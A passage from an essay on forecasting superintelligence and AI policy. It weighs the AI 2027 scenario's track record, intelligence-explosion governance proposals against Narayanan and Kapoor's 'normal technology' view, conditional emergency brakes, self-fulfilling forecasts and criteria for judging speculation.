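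Forecasters have erred in both directions. Steinhardt's forecasters overestimated how quickly programs would get better at recognising images altered to fool them. Early researchers were much too optimistic about machines that could do everything people do, while recent forecasters were too pessimistic about machines that pass particular tests. Both errors make sense if passing a test is easier than acquiring the general ability that people take it to measure. So forecasters who have underestimated test scores shouldn't automatically bring forward their predicted date for superintelligence.

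*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors published in April 2025, gives critics an unusual amount to check. It is a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule, but that the quantities they had forecast had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, they expected AI agents to score 85% on a test of software repair by mid-2025, but the best reported score at the end of the year was about 81%.

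If the 65% pace continued, a milestone the authors predicted for March 2027, 23 months after publication, would take about 35 months and arrive in March 2028. For most purposes that is a small error. But the predictions for 2025 mostly extended existing trends, whereas the predicted intelligence explosion depends on feedback that hadn't yet begun. Getting the first year roughly right is evidence that the authors understand current AI, but much weaker evidence that they are right about the explosion.

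### Acting when experts disagree

Given this record, governments can't expect forecasters to settle the question before they have to act. Chan and colleagues, whose model of AI research makes an intelligence explosion look possible, want governments to prepare now and activate stronger measures as evidence emerges. They think normal policymaking would be too slow once an explosion was under way.

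The proposals give priority to finding out what is happening inside AI companies. Companies would tell governments and independent auditors how much of their research AI carries out, how fast their algorithms improve and what incidents occur. Some auditors might work inside the companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. Other proposals would let governments slow an intelligence explosion by, for example, limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period, preparing ways to pause particular work in data centers, and testing some systems only on networks with no outside connection. A third group would help society cope, through emergency plans, medical defenses against engineered viruses, and safeguards against governments that misuse AI.

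Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a very different view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that transform societies over decades because people and organisations have to learn how to use them. They expect people to remain in control and consider a sudden leap to superintelligence a poor basis for policy. They recommend building resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. They oppose attempts to confine powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because relying on those companies would make society more fragile if one of them failed.

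The two sides have more in common than this suggests. The table compares some of the proposals. Narayanan and Kapoor haven't judged every one, so the last column is partly inferred from their general arguments.

| Measure | Use in an intelligence explosion | Use if AI is a normal technology | Acceptable to both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on incidents and on AI's share of research | Early warning | Evidence of which harms occur | Yes |
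| Independent audits | Show whether people still oversee the systems | Test companies' claims about safety | Yes |
| Defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Yes |
| Emergency plans | Save time | Help with smaller crises | Probably |
| Limits on increases in capability | Slow the explosion | Delay benefits | No |

Some of this agreement is explicit. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with several *AI 2027* authors, agreeing that companies should be more transparent, that governments should be better able to track AI, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. Even on limits, the two sides' views overlap somewhat. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such rules to slow every company except a favourite, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentrated power.

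People who disagree about probabilities can also agree on a measure that takes effect only after a warning. Suppose an emergency brake on AI research costs 10 and averts a loss of 60 if an explosion is coming. A believer who puts the chance at 0.3 expects a net gain of 8 from applying the brake today, while a sceptic who puts it at 0.02 expects a net loss of 8.8. Now suppose auditors recognise 90% of explosions in time and raise a false alarm in 5% of cases where none is coming. If the government applies the brake only after an alarm, the sceptic expects a benefit of 0.02 × 0.9 × 60 = 1.08. The chance of an alarm is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067, so the expected cost is 0.67 and the sceptic's expected net gain is 0.41. The believer's is 13.15, compared with 8 from applying the brake today.

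This compromise works only if the alarm is accurate and comes early enough. If the auditors raised a false alarm in 10% of cases instead of 5%, the sceptic would expect a small loss and should refuse. The alarm may come too late if progress happens in a few large steps. Better measurement is therefore useful to both sides, since it could turn a brake that only one of them wants into one that both would accept.

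### False precision and forecasts that change events

Speculation can also do harm when it looks more exact than it is. *SAVE 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide system in which people and AI models would register predictions, and anyone could search the combined result. It warns that a single unconditional forecast can hide disagreement and create false certainty, and proposes showing rival scenarios and their assumptions. But one of its sample questions is what the weather and rush-hour traffic in Beijing will be like on the evening of 5 July 2050. Nobody can forecast the weather of a particular evening 24 years ahead. The best possible answer would describe what early July will usually be like by then, so attaching it to an exact date adds no information.

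They also need a way to reward forecasters before 2050. Where facts aren't yet available, the system might score a prediction partly by comparing it with other people's. Zhang and colleagues would label these scores provisional, but forecasters might still learn that they score better by agreeing with one another. If most of them shared a mistake, the scores could make it look well supported.

*AI 2027* shows how precision can mislead even when the authors are open about their uncertainty. At publication, their median estimates for the main events were later than the year in the title. A vivid story with dates is easier to remember than its qualifications, and many readers took the scenario for a firm prediction.

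Publishing a forecast can also change whether it comes true. Nordmann notes that the computer industry used Moore's law as a roadmap, so the prediction partly fulfilled itself. Chan and colleagues describe a more dangerous example. If a state believes that an intelligence explosion will give its rival a decisive advantage, it may threaten or attack the rival first. The forecast could then cause a war even if no explosion was possible.

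A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. Jedlička argues that his "social singularity" could include enough opposition to AI to prevent a technological singularity. He points to early signs such as hunger strikes against advanced AI and the 2023 strike in which American screenwriters demanded rules on its use. He accepts that such protests are still too small to stop AI from spreading, and that the timing of social upheavals is very hard to predict. His examples show that people act on what they expect of AI, but not that they will ever act on the scale his concept requires.

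A forecaster can sometimes allow for how people will react to a forecast. Suppose a disaster has a 0.3 chance of happening if nobody issues a warning, and that announcing a probability p leads people to take precautions that lower the chance to 0.3 × (1 − p). If the forecaster announces 0.3, the chance falls to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the forecast is too high. The only forecast that stays accurate after people hear it is about 0.23, the value at which p equals 0.3 × (1 − p).

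Nobody knows how strongly people will react to a forecast, so it is safer to make it conditional. "There is a 0.3 chance of disaster if governments do nothing" remains true after governments act. A conditional forecast is also fairer to the forecaster, because a successful warning otherwise looks like a false alarm. But nobody can check a conditional forecast once its condition has failed. Since something always changes, a forecaster who always adds "if nothing changes" can never be proved wrong.

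### Tests for a piece of speculation

Philosophers have proposed ways to keep the benefits of speculation while avoiding some of these drawbacks. Grunwald accepts that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies if its authors make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he denies that it counts as applied ethics. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* treats it as practical ethics about less immediate problems. The label matters less than Grunwald's condition. *The value and pitfalls of speculation about science and technology in bioethics* similarly advises stating one's assumptions openly and checking them against research in other fields.

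Together with the value of information and the record of past forecasts, this advice suggests five questions to ask about any speculative claim:

- Could any answer that researchers might realistically reach change what somebody does?
- Does the conclusion still contain every "if" that the argument began with?
- Have people who know the relevant fields checked the assumptions?
- Will some part of the claim come true or fail early enough to act on?
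- Would the claim still hold after people had heard it and reacted?

A forecast that superintelligence will build atomic assemblers within a month of its arrival is not very useful. It is hard to name a decision that depends on whether they take a month or a year, and the prediction can't be tested until superintelligence exists. Chemists and engineers could check some of its assumptions before then, but not how many experiments a superintelligence would need to build them.

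A much better question for speculation is whether experiments in AI research have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone looks unlikely, and a government could watch the supply of chips more closely. AI companies could investigate this now by checking how well small experiments have predicted the results of large ones. Publicizing the answer wouldn't change it. However, companies that dislike regulation might have a reason to publish only the results that suit them, so an independent auditor should see the rest.
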